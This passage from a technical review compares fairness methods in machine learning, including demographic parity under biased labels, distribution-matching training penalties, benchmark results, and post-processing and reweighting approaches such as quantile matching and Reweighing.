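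Demographic parity does not use labels, but the prediction loss still does, and that loss largely determines which people the model selects. In the example, the model selects 40% of group 0 and 25% of group 1, so a penalty would push it to close the 15-point gap. The 75 unselected patients in group 1 all have the same label, although 25 of them are ill. If the model selected 15 of them at random, on average five would be ill and ten healthy. Selection rates would then be equal, but the model would still select only 30 of the 50 ill patients in group 1.

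### When parity makes predictions more accurate

Rychener and colleagues worked out when demographic parity can correct for biased labels. If people's probabilities of a positive outcome, given their features, have the same distribution in both groups, then some predictor with the lowest possible error satisfies demographic parity. This condition may hold for the outcome that matters, such as intellectual potential, but fail for the recorded one, such as university grades. In that case, enforcing parity gives the model a property that the best predictor of the true outcome has.

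Their example has one useful feature, which is 0 or 1, and four equally common types of people.

| Group | Feature | True probability | Probability of a positive label | Prediction without parity | Prediction with parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | positive | positive |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | negative | negative |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | negative | positive |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | negative | negative |

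Without parity, the model gives positive predictions to half of group 1 and none of group 0. Enforcing parity raises the error rate on the recorded labels from 35% to 40% but lowers the error rate on the true outcome from 40% to 30%. A developer who checked only the recorded labels would think the model had become worse.

The benefit is less certain than the paper suggests, because another rule with equal rates has the same error rate on the labels. In group 0, both types of people have the same probability of a positive label, so the model could just as well select those with a feature of 0. Its error rate would still be 40% on the labels, but 50% on the true outcome, which is worse than without parity. If the labels were even slightly informative within group 0, with probabilities of 0.41 and 0.39 instead of 0.4, the better rule would have the lower error rate on the labels. Parity can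 therefore correct how many people a model selects from each group, but the labels must still contain some information about whom to select.

Equal overall success rates are not enough to meet the condition. In a second example from Rychener and colleagues, half the people in each group succeed. In group 1, a fifth of people have a success probability of 0.9 and the rest have 0.4. In group 0, a fifth have 0.3 and the rest have 0.55. The most accurate model predicts success for everyone whose probability is above 0.5, which is 20% of group 1 and 80% of group 0. Enforcing parity here would make predictions less accurate even though the labels are correct.

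A developer who has only biased labels cannot test the condition on the true outcome. Justifying a parity penalty then requires outside knowledge, such as evidence that two groups are equally ill but have unequal access to care. Rychener and colleagues cite empirical evidence that penalties often improve accuracy on the true outcome, but stress that they do not always do so.

### Equal decisions with unequal consequences

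Metrics based on predictions count every refusal equally, no matter how much it costs the person. Suppose a bank refuses 40% of applicants in each group. In group 0, a refused applicant finds another lender and pays $200 more. In group 1, where people have no other lender, a refusal costs $2,000. The gap in refusal rates is zero, but the average loss per applicant is $80 in group 0 and $800 in group 1.

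Rychener and colleagues connect metrics with consequences by interpreting the functions that define an integral probability metric as utility functions, which give the benefit of receiving each score. For ABCC, this means that if the benefit never changes faster than the score, the two groups' average benefits differ by at most the value of ABCC. But the guarantee applies only if a given score has the same benefit in both groups, which is not true in the loan example.

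The kind of error matters as well. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a missed cancer is usually much more harmful than an unnecessary scan. A screening model with equal accuracy in two groups may miss cancers in one and lead to unnecessary scans in the other. Equalising recall would address the missed cancers, but to choose that metric, a developer first has to decide which harm matters most.

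### Fair results on a selected sample

A good metric value also proves little if the audited organisation controls the data behind it. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, found that a sample submitted to an auditor can look both fair and representative even when the full dataset fails the same fairness test. This was harder to achieve with larger samples. They therefore recommend that auditors avoid letting the organisation choose the sample freely and, where possible, keep the right to examine the full dataset.

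## Which training penalties work best when they are compared?

Penalties that compare whole score distributions often leave smaller differences between groups than penalties that compare only average scores, but no penalty has performed best in every comparison. The ranking changes with the dataset, the fairness metric and the effort researchers put into tuning each method.

### How the main competitors work

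A mean-gap penalty compares only the two groups' average scores. The prejudice remover penalises the mutual information between the decision and the group. When there are two groups, Monnier and colleagues' method of estimating this information also uses only the average scores.

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) compares pairs of people instead. It measures whether people with similar scores also tend to belong to the same group. Let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity of two people's scores, usually from a Gaussian kernel, and let Lᵢⱼ be 1 if the two people belong to the same group and 0 if they don't. Then

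HSIC = average of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (average K) × (average L) − 2 × average of K̄ᵢL̄ᵢ

Here K̄ᵢ and L̄ᵢ are person i's average similarities to everyone in the sample. With two groups of N₀ and N₁ people, the formula simplifies to

HSIC = 2 × (N₀N₁/N²)² × squared MMD

where MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel distance described earlier. With the same kernel, the two penalties therefore differ only by a factor. That factor is 0.125 for groups of equal size and 0.016 for a 10% minority, which helps to explain why HSIC needs such large penalty weights. It also means that a weight that works well for equal groups may be too weak for a small minority.

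The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence uses the same three averages as squared MMD, but takes their logarithms:

CS = log(average K within group 0) + log(average K within group 1) − 2 × log(average K between the groups)

The logarithms matter when the groups are far apart. Suppose everyone in group 0 scores 0.1, everyone in group 1 scores 0.9, and the kernel has a bandwidth of 0.1. If the distance between the groups changes slightly, squared MMD changes at a rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹², so gradient descent gets almost no signal. The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence changes at a rate of 160. However, the exact correction for small batches doesn't work for the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, because it applies only to sums of averages.

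Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which tries to guess each person's group from the score. Each round of training has two parts:

1. The adversary's parameters change to make its guesses better.
2. The model's parameters change to lower its own prediction loss and raise the adversary's loss.

A perfect adversary would lower its loss by exactly the mutual information between score and group, so it would penalize the model for any difference between the two groups' score distributions. A real adversary may be too weak to find a difference, or may lag behind the model as the scores change, so the penalty depends on the adversary's state as well as on the model.

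In the earlier example with eleven people, group 0 has scores of 0.4 and 0.9, and group 1 has only scores of 0.5. The two groups have equal averages, so the example shows which penalties can detect a difference that the averages miss. The kernel values below use a bandwidth of 0.1.

| Penalty | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0 |
| Prejudice remover, from average scores | 0 |
| HSIC | 0.09 |
| Squared MMD | 0.71 |
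| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence | 1.06 |
| Adversarial training, perfect adversary | 0.69 |

This advantage disappears if the kernel is too wide. When the bandwidth h is much larger than 1, squared MMD and the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence are both close to the squared mean gap divided by h², and HSIC is proportional to that quantity.

### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

The *FFB* benchmark from 2023 is the largest of these comparisons. Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets, using 14,428 GPU hours. They trained small two-layer networks on tabular data and larger networks on photographs. They varied each method's penalty weight and compared the resulting accuracy and fairness with those of an ordinary model.

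HSIC balanced accuracy and fairness best overall. It did especially well on tabular data, where it reduced the gaps while keeping accuracy high, and less well on images. A larger penalty weight gave smaller gaps for every method except adversarial training, whose results showed no clear pattern, so a developer could not rely on the weight to reach a chosen level of fairness. LAFTR, a related method whose adversary works on the network's internal representation instead of the final score, had the most stable fairness during training.

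The benchmark also tested whether the datasets contain enough bias to compare methods. The table shows the gaps of ordinary models in percentage points, with standard deviations over ten runs.

| Dataset | Groups | Rate gap | ABCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, "attractive" | gender | 52.4 ± 1.3 | 37.7 ± 1.0 |
| Adult | gender | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 18.4 ± 0.7 |
| COMPAS | gender | 13.4 ± 2.5 | 5.8 ± 1.1 |
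| Bank Marketing | age | 10.9 ± 4.3 | 10.6 ± 1.6 |
| ACS-Income | gender | 9.1 ± 0.3 | 8.3 ± 0.2 |
| German Credit | gender | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 4.9 ± 1.8 |
| KDD Census | race | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 3.3 ± 0.2 |
| ACS-Employment | gender | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| ACS-Mobility | race | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 1.2 ± 0.2 |

Han and colleagues advise against using the last four datasets in the table and Bank Marketing. On ACS-Employment and ACS-Mobility, a penalty has almost no rate gap to remove. On German Credit and Bank Marketing, the gap is larger but varies too much between runs. ABCC varies less on both datasets, probably because it averages over all thresholds and so depends less on the few people with scores near 0.5. This makes it useful for comparisons on small datasets, even when the penalty targets something else.

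The benchmark used ABCC only to evaluate models and did not include a penalty on it.

### Text and language models

Han and colleagues also tested three penalties (the mean gap, HSIC and the prejudice remover) on Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. They grouped the comments by the gender or race mentioned in them. BERT, an early language model, turned each comment into a list of numbers, and a small network used those numbers to predict toxicity.

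The ordinary model was 68% accurate. Its rate gap was 8.2 points for gender and 4.6 for race, and its ABCC was 4.4 for gender and 1.7 for race. As on other data, improving fairness usually reduced accuracy. Changing the penalty weight affected the ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions but had no clear effect on the rate gap or ABCC, perhaps partly because the gaps were already small and noisy. The experiment is a limited guide to large models because it classified fixed vectors and did not test the penalties on text that a language model writes.

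### Penalising ABCC and the maximum gap

Jin and colleagues tested ABCC directly as a training penalty, comparing it with several older methods and with their own method, DiffMCDP, which lowers the largest smoothed gap between the cumulative curves. One of the older methods, FairMixup, applies a penalty along a path of blends between the two groups' data.

For each method, the comparison uses the fairest model that kept at least 95% of the ordinary model's average precision on validation data. Average precision measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The table shows ABCC and then the maximum gap on test data, in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

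| Penalty | Adult | Bank Marketing | CelebA, "attractive" | CelebA, "wavy hair" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 / 36.6 | 9.8 / 25.4 | 37.2 / 54.9 | 28.9 / 49.0 |
| Adversarial training | 13.0 / 29.3 | 4.0 / 17.5 | 30.7 / 47.5 | 25.3 / 43.1 |
| Mean gap | 9.0 / 22.4 | 2.1 / 14.0 | 21.3 / 36.4 | 17.0 / 29.2 |
| FairMixup | 7.3 / 24.9 | 3.0 / 13.2 | 14.2 / 35.5 | 18.0 / 39.6 |
| ABCC | 7.8 / 21.2 | 2.2 / 14.7 | 15.7 / 28.9 | 13.7 / 23.8 |
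| Maximum gap (DiffMCDP) | 6.1 / 11.5 | 1.8 / 11.0 | 16.0 / 23.1 | 15.4 / 20.3 |

The ABCC penalty cut ABCC by between 53% and 77%, so gradient descent on this metric works in practice. The ABCC penalty did better than the mean-gap penalty on three of the four tasks. On Bank Marketing, the difference was smaller than the standard deviations. On the two image tasks, the improvement over the mean-gap penalty came with a loss of about 1.7 to 1.8 points of average precision.

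But penalising ABCC was not always the best way to lower it. DiffMCDP reached a lower ABCC on both tabular datasets, while the ABCC penalty did better on "wavy hair" and the two were practically equal on "attractive". One possible reason is that Jin and colleagues' ABCC penalty smooths the curves, so training minimises an approximation of the metric they measure afterwards. With the sorted formula, training would minimise the metric itself.

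DiffMCDP had the lowest maximum gap on all four tasks. Its advantage was largest on Adult, where its maximum gap was just over half that of the next best method. A bank that expects to change its threshold would benefit more from a lower maximum gap than from a small improvement in ABCC. However, DiffMCDP lowered average precision on Adult from 76.8 to 73.9.

### The Cauchy-Schwarz results

In December 2025, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* compared five penalties on four tabular datasets and one image dataset, with ten random splits of each. The table shows results for men and women on three of the datasets. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, followed by the rate gap and the equal-opportunity gap (the rate gap among people with a positive label) in percentage points.

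| Penalty | Adult | COMPAS | ACS-Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 / 16.5 / 8.4 | 66.9 / 13.2 / 11.4 | 82.0 / 10.3 / 2.1 |
| Mean gap | 82.4 / 1.3 / 20.2 | 64.2 / 5.8 / 6.8 | 81.3 / 1.0 / 5.4 |
| HSIC | 82.9 / 2.7 / 18.5 | 63.2 / 1.8 / 2.6 | 81.4 / 1.5 / 5.0 |
| Prejudice remover | 81.8 / 0.7 / 12.5 | 65.0 / 3.9 / 3.9 | 80.0 / 0.4 / 4.5 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3 / 2.4 / 2.3 | 64.3 / 1.3 / 0.4 | 81.9 / 0.8 / 0.9 |

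Each of the five datasets has two protected attributes, which makes ten comparisons. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty had the smallest rate gap in five of them, the prejudice remover in four and the mean-gap penalty in one. Compared with HSIC, which did best in the earlier benchmark, the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty had a smaller rate gap in all ten and higher accuracy in five. Every penalty reduced accuracy much more on the CelebA photographs, from 78% to between about 62% and 67%.

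The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty produced the smallest equal-opportunity gap in nine of the ten comparisons. On Adult and ACS-Income, the other penalties made this gap between men and women larger than it was without any penalty. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty compares the groups' overall predictions, as the other penalties in the table do, and doesn't use true labels, so its formula alone doesn't explain why the equal-opportunity gap fell.

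A second experiment on Adult, which combined the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty with a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence (another distance between distributions), suggests this benefit may be fragile. The rate gap stayed at about 2.5 points, but the equal-opportunity gap rose from 2.3 to 13.4.

Closing both gaps on Adult can also give women a higher false positive rate than men, which neither metric measures. In the version of the data described earlier, 30.9% of men and 11.2% of women have high incomes. Suppose a model finds half of the high earners in each group and wrongly predicts a high income for 2% of the men without one. To give both groups the same share of positive predictions, it must wrongly predict a high income for about 13% of the women without one.

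The paper's theoretical case is weaker than its results. It proves that, for normal distributions, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and presents this as evidence of tighter control over unfairness. But a smaller value doesn't make a penalty stricter. Dividing any penalty by ten also makes it smaller, and multiplying its weight by ten would cancel the change. The inequality shows that a small Kullback-Leibler divergence guarantees a small Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, but not the reverse.

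The main experiments use a bandwidth of 10, although the paper also describes setting it from the median distance between samples. If the value of 10 applies to scores between 0 and 1, the penalty is nearly equal to the squared mean gap divided by 100. Its advantage over the mean-gap penalty would then have to come from the squaring, the tuning or other parts of the training.

### A rerun of the density-based penalty

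Monnier and colleagues compared their mutual-information penalty with the method of Cho and colleagues, which uses kernel density estimation to estimate approval rates. They reran that method themselves and made the comparison on the Adult dataset, with 20 groups defined by sex and race.

An ordinary model had an accuracy of 84.6%, and its groups' rates of positive predictions differed from the overall rate by a total of 1.10. At the three penalty weights tested, the two methods gave the following results:

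| Share of maximum weight | Mutual information: accuracy / total difference | Density-based: accuracy / total difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.4% / 0.61 | 76.0% / 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 82.7% / 0.54 | 67.6% / 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 78.8% / 0.19 | 60.2% / 0.08 |

The density-based method removed almost all of the difference, but at best it was about as accurate as predicting a low income for everybody, which removes the difference entirely. At the two higher weights, the method was both less accurate and less fair than that rule.

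These weights were therefore too large, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when properly tuned. A comparison at lower weights, where the density-based method might reach a total difference of 0.2 or 0.5, would be more informative. The mutual-information method had the opposite problem at half its maximum weight. Its mutual information was 0.029, slightly above the ordinary model's 0.028, so the penalty had not reduced the metric it targets.

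### Two systems at Google

Most of this evidence comes from public datasets, but Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019) describe in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* how Google applied a penalty called MinDiff to two large production systems. MinDiff compares two groups' scores only among people or items with a negative label, so it targets false positives. Training needs group labels for only part of the data.

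The original penalty was the correlation between score and group. Like the covariance constraint described earlier, it is zero whenever the groups' average scores are equal. The correlation also divides by the standard deviation of all scores, so a model can reduce it by spreading the scores further apart. Prost and colleagues replaced it with MMD to compare the groups' score distributions.

The first test compared the correlation and MMD versions of the penalty on the Adult dataset, using a small network and averaging 20 runs for each penalty weight. Without a penalty, the network was 84.5% accurate and had a gap of about 0.12 between the false-positive rates of men and women. The correlation penalty could not reduce the gap below 0.02, even at weights that lowered accuracy to 65%. MMD reduced it to less than 0.01 while accuracy stayed above 83%. At small weights, the two performed about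 equally well. Gaussian and Laplace kernels gave similar results, and the best kernel widths were between 0.1 and 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the scores.

The first production system was a classifier whose positive predictions were undesirable for the people affected. Its false-positive rate was higher for a protected group than for the majority. The protected group's rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD. Both versions left performance on the main task about the same. Prost and colleagues don't report the ratio without a penalty, so the total benefit is unknown.

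The second system was a recommender that ranks items by the chance that a user will click on them. The team took pairs of items of which the user had clicked only one, and measured how often the system ranked the clicked item higher. They then compared this share between cases where the clicked item belonged to a particular group and cases where it didn't. To reduce the gap, they penalised any dependence between two differences within each pair:

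score difference = score of clicked item − score of unclicked item

group difference = group of clicked item − group of unclicked item

The correlation version reduced the total gap by 60%. MMD reduced the remaining gap by 65%, for a total reduction of 86%. Online experiments showed no loss in the system's overall performance.

These results show that a distribution-based penalty can work at industrial scale without a noticeable loss of performance. They are less useful for choosing between methods, because the systems are anonymous, the figures have no error margins and the only other method compared was the correlation penalty.

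### Why the comparisons disagree

Results for the same penalty and dataset can differ widely between papers. With the mean-gap penalty on Adult and gender as the protected attribute, the remaining rate gap was 15.6 points in *Retiring ΔDP*, 7.8 in Jin and colleagues' experiments and 1.3 in the Cauchy-Schwarz paper. These differences are larger than most differences between penalties within a single paper.

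The Jin paper defines its metric as the gap between mean scores, but several of its values are higher than ABCC, which is impossible for a mean gap. They are probably rate gaps at a fixed threshold, in which case they aren't comparable with mean gaps.

Data preparation also causes papers to disagree. Han and colleagues found that published accuracies differed by up to 17 percentage points on Adult and 9 on German Credit. The fairness methods may explain some of this, but the papers also cleaned and split the data differently. The effect is even clearer on ACS-Employment, where an ordinary model had an ABCC of 7.1 points between men and women in *Retiring ΔDP*, which used 3.2 million people, but only 0.6 in the benchmark, which used 378,817. The benchmark's version is a much weaker test of a penalty because it has hardly any bias to remove.

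The benchmark's training settings are reported inconsistently. One passage gives an initial learning rate of 0.001, halved every 50 steps, while a table gives 0.01, divided by ten every 50 steps. Because fairness fluctuates during training, this difference could affect the ranking.

Unequal tuning can also make a method look worse than it is. In the Cauchy-Schwarz paper, HSIC left a rate gap of 7.9 points between racial groups on Adult, compared with 2.2 for the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty. But the HSIC model was more accurate than the ordinary one (85.0% compared with 84.4%), which suggests that its penalty weight was too low for a fair comparison. With a higher weight, HSIC might have lost some accuracy but left a much smaller gap. The paper also includes curves that avoid this problem by showing the gap at every level of accuracy. In those curves, the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty had the lowest rate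 gap at most accuracy levels.

Part of a fairness penalty's apparent success can come from other settings. The Cauchy-Schwarz objective also contains an ordinary penalty on large parameters, which keeps the model simple. On Adult, raising the weight of this parameter penalty from 0.001 to 10 reduced the rate gap from 7.2 to 4.2 points, while raising the weight of the fairness penalty fivefold reduced it from 6.7 to 2.8. A competing method without the same tuning of the parameter penalty would be at a disadvantage unrelated to its measure of fairness.

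Finally, a method usually does best on the metric it minimises. DiffMCDP had the lowest maximum gap on all four tasks but the lowest ABCC on only two. Monnier and colleagues' method generally had lower mutual information than the density-based one, but the density-based one had smaller differences between approval rates. Monnier and colleagues acknowledge that judging every method by a single type of metric would favour the methods built on it. A metric that none of the methods minimises would be a fairer test, provided it measures a difference that matters for the decisions being made.

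## When does changing the data or the finished scores work better than a penalty?

Adjusting finished scores tends to work best when the model is already accurate and the organisation is allowed to use each person's group when making decisions. It also needs no gradient, because a procedure that sets a single number can try many values and keep the best, even if the metric's derivative is zero everywhere. A penalty needs a gradient because training changes thousands or millions of parameters at once.

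### Adjusting scores with MADD

MADD, the histogram version of ABPC, has no useful gradient because it counts people in bins. Verger and colleagues nevertheless use it to correct a trained model. Their method moves each group's score distribution towards the distribution of all students together:

new distribution of group 0 = (1 − c) × old distribution of group 0 + c × distribution of all students

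Group 1 has the same formula. The coefficient c (λ in the paper) runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which gives both groups the same distribution. Subtracting one group's formula from the other's shows that the difference between the groups is multiplied by 1 − c, and so, with enough data, is MADD.

Students keep their order within their group. A student at the 70th percentile of group 0 receives the score at the 70th percentile of group 0's new distribution. The full procedure has four steps:

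1. Train a model in the usual way and use it to score a validation set.
2. Calculate the adjusted scores for 1,000 values of c.
3. For each value, calculate (1 − k) × share of wrong decisions + k × MADD/2.
4. Keep the c with the lowest result and use it to adjust the scores of new students.

The trade-off parameter k (θ in the paper) sets how much weight fairness gets. Verger and colleagues used 0.5, which weights one percentage point of error the same as 0.02 of MADD.

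On simulated scores for 10,000 people per group, the best c was 0.97. It reduced half of MADD from 0.598 to 0.063 and raised the error rate from 36.1% to 39.0%. The test on real data used one of the Open University courses, with students grouped by poverty. Half of MADD fell from 0.431 to 0.158 at its lowest, while the error rate rose only from 33.2% to 33.6%. The validation set had only about 700 students, and the curve was too noisy to identify the best c precisely. At the chosen c of 0.80, the theory predicts that half of MADD would be 0.09, which is lower than any value the researchers measured on this course. They also measured these results on the same data they used to choose c, so results for new students could be somewhat worse.

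Partial adjustment can give very different new scores to two people in the same group whose original scores were nearly equal. Suppose two groups are the same size, with scores close to 0.1 in group 0 and close to 0.9 in group 1. With c = 0.4, each group's new distribution is 80% its own old one and 20% the other group's. The top fifth of group 0 moves from about 0.1 to about 0.9, while the rest of the group stays near 0.1.

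### Matching scores by rank

Quantile matching avoids these jumps by moving everyone's score. It replaces each score with the average of the scores at that rank across all groups. The table shows an example with three people per group and equal weights.

| Rank in group | Group 0 | Group 1 | New score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Highest | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |

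ABCC is the average distance between scores of the same rank, so it falls from 0.3 to 0. With a threshold of 0.5, a bank would have approved nobody in group 0 and two of three people in group 1 using the old scores, but it approves one person in each group using the new ones. It could have made the same decisions with the old scores by using thresholds of 0.35 for group 0 and 0.7 for group 1.

The main objection to the method is that it can give different scores to people who are equally likely to repay. In the example, one person in each group had a score of 0.4. If the original scores were accurate, the two were equally likely to repay, but the one in group 0 now scores 0.60 and the one in group 1 scores 0.30.

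Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, proved that no other way of achieving identical distributions has a lower squared error, provided that the original predictions are the best possible and each group's weight is its share of the population:

new score = Σ pₛ × Fₛ⁻¹(q), where q is the person's rank in their own group

Here pₛ is group s's share of the population, and Fₛ⁻¹(q) is the score at rank q in that group. The argument has three parts. First, the squared error of any prediction is unavoidable noise plus its squared distance from the best unconstrained prediction, so we can reduce only the distance. Second, parity requires every group to have the same score distribution, and keeping each group's scores in order minimizes the squared distance they move. Third, this leaves one score to choose for each rank, and the weighted average of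 the groups' scores at that rank minimizes the weighted squared distance from them.

In the example, the scores move by 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, so parity adds 0.024 to the mean squared error. If group 1 made up 80% of the population, the new scores would be 0.36, 0.54 and 0.72. The minority's scores would then move four times as far as the majority's.

A penalty on the squared Wasserstein-2 distance pulls the same pairs of scores together, but more slowly. Suppose the groups are equally large, and a fully flexible model that knows each person's group is trained to minimise squared error plus λ times this squared distance. The gap between the groups' scores at every rank then shrinks to 1/(1 + 4λ) of its original size, so a fifth of it remains when λ = 1. Under these conditions, gradient descent can at best approach a result that sorting gives directly.

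A developer can stop part of the way here too. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) describes points on the path between each group's distribution and the common one. If every score in the example moves only half of the way, ABCC halves to 0.15 and the added squared error is a quarter as large, about 0.006. The first half of the correction is therefore much cheaper than the second. (The paper itself extends the approach to counterfactual fairness, which asks whether a person would have received the same prediction as a member of another group.)

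### How well rank matching works on real data

Chzhen and colleagues turn the formula into an algorithm that works with any trained model. Only the original model needs labels. The adjustment uses people whose features and groups are known but whose outcomes need not be:

1. Score the unlabelled people in each group and add a tiny random number to each score to break ties.
2. Split each group in half and sort both halves.
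3. For a new person, find the rank of their score in the first half of their own group.
4. Look up the score at that rank in the second half of every group, and average these scores using the groups' shares as weights.

The fairness guarantee holds for any model, however poor, and any population. If the smaller group has N unlabelled people, the expected maximum gap is at most 6/√(N + 1), so about 3,600 people are enough to keep it below 0.1. No such guarantee exists for a neural network trained with a fixed penalty weight.

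The researchers used five datasets to predict quantities such as crime rates and student grades. The table shows results for random forests, averaged over 30 splits of the data, with mean squared error first and the maximum gap second. The training-time method, by Agarwal and colleagues, enforces demographic parity.

| Dataset | No correction | Training-time method | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|
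| Communities and Crime | 0.020 / 0.45 | 0.029 / 0.13 | 0.033 / 0.08 |
| Law school | 0.046 / 0.11 | 0.050 / 0.04 | 0.064 / 0.02 |
| Youth survey | 0.055 / 0.55 | 0.065 / 0.07 | 0.070 / 0.03 |
| Student performance | 3.59 / 0.45 | 3.87 / 0.07 | 4.18 / 0.02 |
| University grades | 1.31 / 0.10 | 1.40 / 0.02 | 1.49 / 0.01 |

Quantile matching had the smallest gap and the largest error on every dataset. The results show that it enforces parity reliably, but not that it beats the other method at an equal level of fairness. Tuning may have contributed to the difference, because for each method the researchers considered only settings with an error within about 10% of the lowest, then chose the fairest. This limited how much accuracy a competing method could give up, whereas quantile matching aims for full parity however much accuracy it loses.

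### Correcting only high scores, or without knowing the group

An organisation that acts only on high scores doesn't need parity across the whole range. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) matches ranks only above a chosen threshold, much as De Vos and colleagues restricted their penalty. The user sets the threshold and the share of each group that should end up above it. With a threshold of 0.5 and a share of one third, the top person in each group in the example again gets 0.6. The others keep their scores, except that the 0.6 in group 1 drops to 0.5 so that it doesn't exceed the threshold. The added squared error is 0.015, compared with 0.024 for full matching, and a bank using the same threshold would make the same decisions in both cases.

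Both versions need each person's group when they make a prediction. Without it, a method that adjusts only the score can't treat the two people with a score of 0.4 differently. To do that, a method has to use their other features.

*Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024) does this with a second model that estimates the probability of each group from a person's features. The method allows only a fixed grid of possible predictions and requires each value to be given at about the same rate in every group. In effect, each value has an adjustment for each group that makes it more or less likely to be chosen, weighted by how much more or less likely than average the person's features make that group. Someone whose features reveal nothing about their group gets no adjustment and tends to receive a value near their original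 prediction. The final choice is partly random.

The algorithm learns the Lagrange multipliers by gradient descent, using data from one unlabelled person at a time. This is easier than training a network with a penalty because the function is convex and the trained model stays fixed. If the two models are accurate, the excess error and the unfairness both shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) also connects the best predictor of this kind to optimal transport, so the theory now covers cases where the group is unknown as well.

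Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), at the lender Discover Financial Services, adjust the inputs to a trained model in *Model-agnostic bias mitigation methods with regressor distribution control for Wasserstein-based fairness metrics*. They identify the features that contribute most to ABCC, then compress or stretch them before feeding them into the model. If income drives most of the gap, for example, the method might pull all incomes towards a middle value. Finally, they recalibrate the scores to match actual outcomes again.

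The method chooses how strongly to compress each feature by minimising prediction loss plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance. Although this objective includes a penalty, the method searches it with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to pick the next setting and needs no derivatives or retraining. Measuring the distance requires each person's group, but using the finished model does not. On synthetic examples, the method did better than searching for fairer training settings. It can work only when few features need adjusting, because Bayesian optimisation becomes slow with many variables.

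### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting changes the data instead of the model or its scores. The classic method, Reweighing, gives each person a weight based on their group a and label y:

weight = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

Suppose a bank has 50 past borrowers in each group. In group 0, 40 repaid, and in group 1, 30 did, so 70% repaid overall.

| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
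| Group 0, repaid | 40 | 0.875 | 35 |
| Group 0, defaulted | 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Group 1, repaid | 30 | 1.167 | 35 |
| Group 1, defaulted | 20 | 0.75 | 15 |

In the weighted data, 70% of each group repaid, so the label no longer depends on the group. The bank can then train any model that accepts weights.

Counting fails when the label is continuous, such as a grade average, because a particular value may occur only once. *FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) replaces the probabilities with estimated densities. One version uses kernel density estimation, and the other counts the people within a fixed distance. Both calculate the densities once, before training starts, so the densities don't have to be differentiated, which avoids the vanishing gradients that affect a penalty on ABPC. But a density estimate that is too low in a thinly populated region gives a few people too much influence, because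 someone whose combination of group and label appears one-fifth as often as it would if the two were independent gets a weight of 5.

The goal is separation, which extends equalized odds to continuous labels. Xi and Yu prove that their method achieves it on the training data if features are independent of group among people with the same label. The weights then make group useless for predicting the label, so the model doesn't use it. Real data will often violate this independence assumption. For example, family income may differ by race among law students with the same grades.

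The experiments used linear regression and measured separation by how much information the predictions give about race once the true label is known. On crime data, the neighbour-counting version cut this from 0.191 to 0.022, and a penalty by Berk and colleagues cut it to 0.043. Both had a mean squared error of 0.024, compared with 0.020 for the untreated model. On law-school data, reweighting cut the measure from 0.056 to 0.014 and the penalty cut it to 0.023, again with similar errors. Xi and Yu acknowledge that none of the competing methods was designed for separation, so these results don't show that reweighting would beat a penalty with the same goal. Reweighting is simpler to use because it has no penalty weight to set, but that also means the user cannot choose how much accuracy to trade for fairness.

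### The comparison by Cruz and Hardt

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) is the largest test of post-processing against other methods. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets with between 49,000 and 2.3 million rows each. Five of the datasets came from the American Community Survey and one from a survey of medical spending. They measured fairness by the largest gap in equalized odds between any two groups, and their main experiments compared four racial groups.

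Cruz and Hardt combined ordinary models, such as neural networks and gradient-boosted trees (sequences of small decision trees that correct each other's errors), with two methods that change the data and three that change the training. They trained each of the 20 combinations 50 times per dataset with different settings, and compared the results with a simple form of post-processing that gives each group its own threshold.

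Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors had distorted earlier comparisons. One was that researchers often required post-processing to equalise error rates exactly, while letting other methods leave a gap. Exact equality reduces accuracy because it can require partly random decisions for some groups. Cruz and Hardt instead calculated the best thresholds for every permitted gap, in steps of 0.01.

The other error was to compare methods built on different underlying models. A fairness method may look good only because its scores are more accurate. To detect this, Cruz and Hardt reversed the correction, which they call unprocessing. They kept each model's scores but chose new group thresholds for accuracy alone. They did this for all 1,000 models on a dataset, then picked the most accurate one on validation data, regardless of fairness, and post-processed it.

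On every dataset, this single model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the 95% confidence intervals. An older theorem by Hardt and colleagues helps explain the result. If a model's scores are close to the best possible, then choosing the best threshold for each group gives a classifier close to the best possible fair one. Gradient-boosted trees probably produce scores that good on data of this kind.

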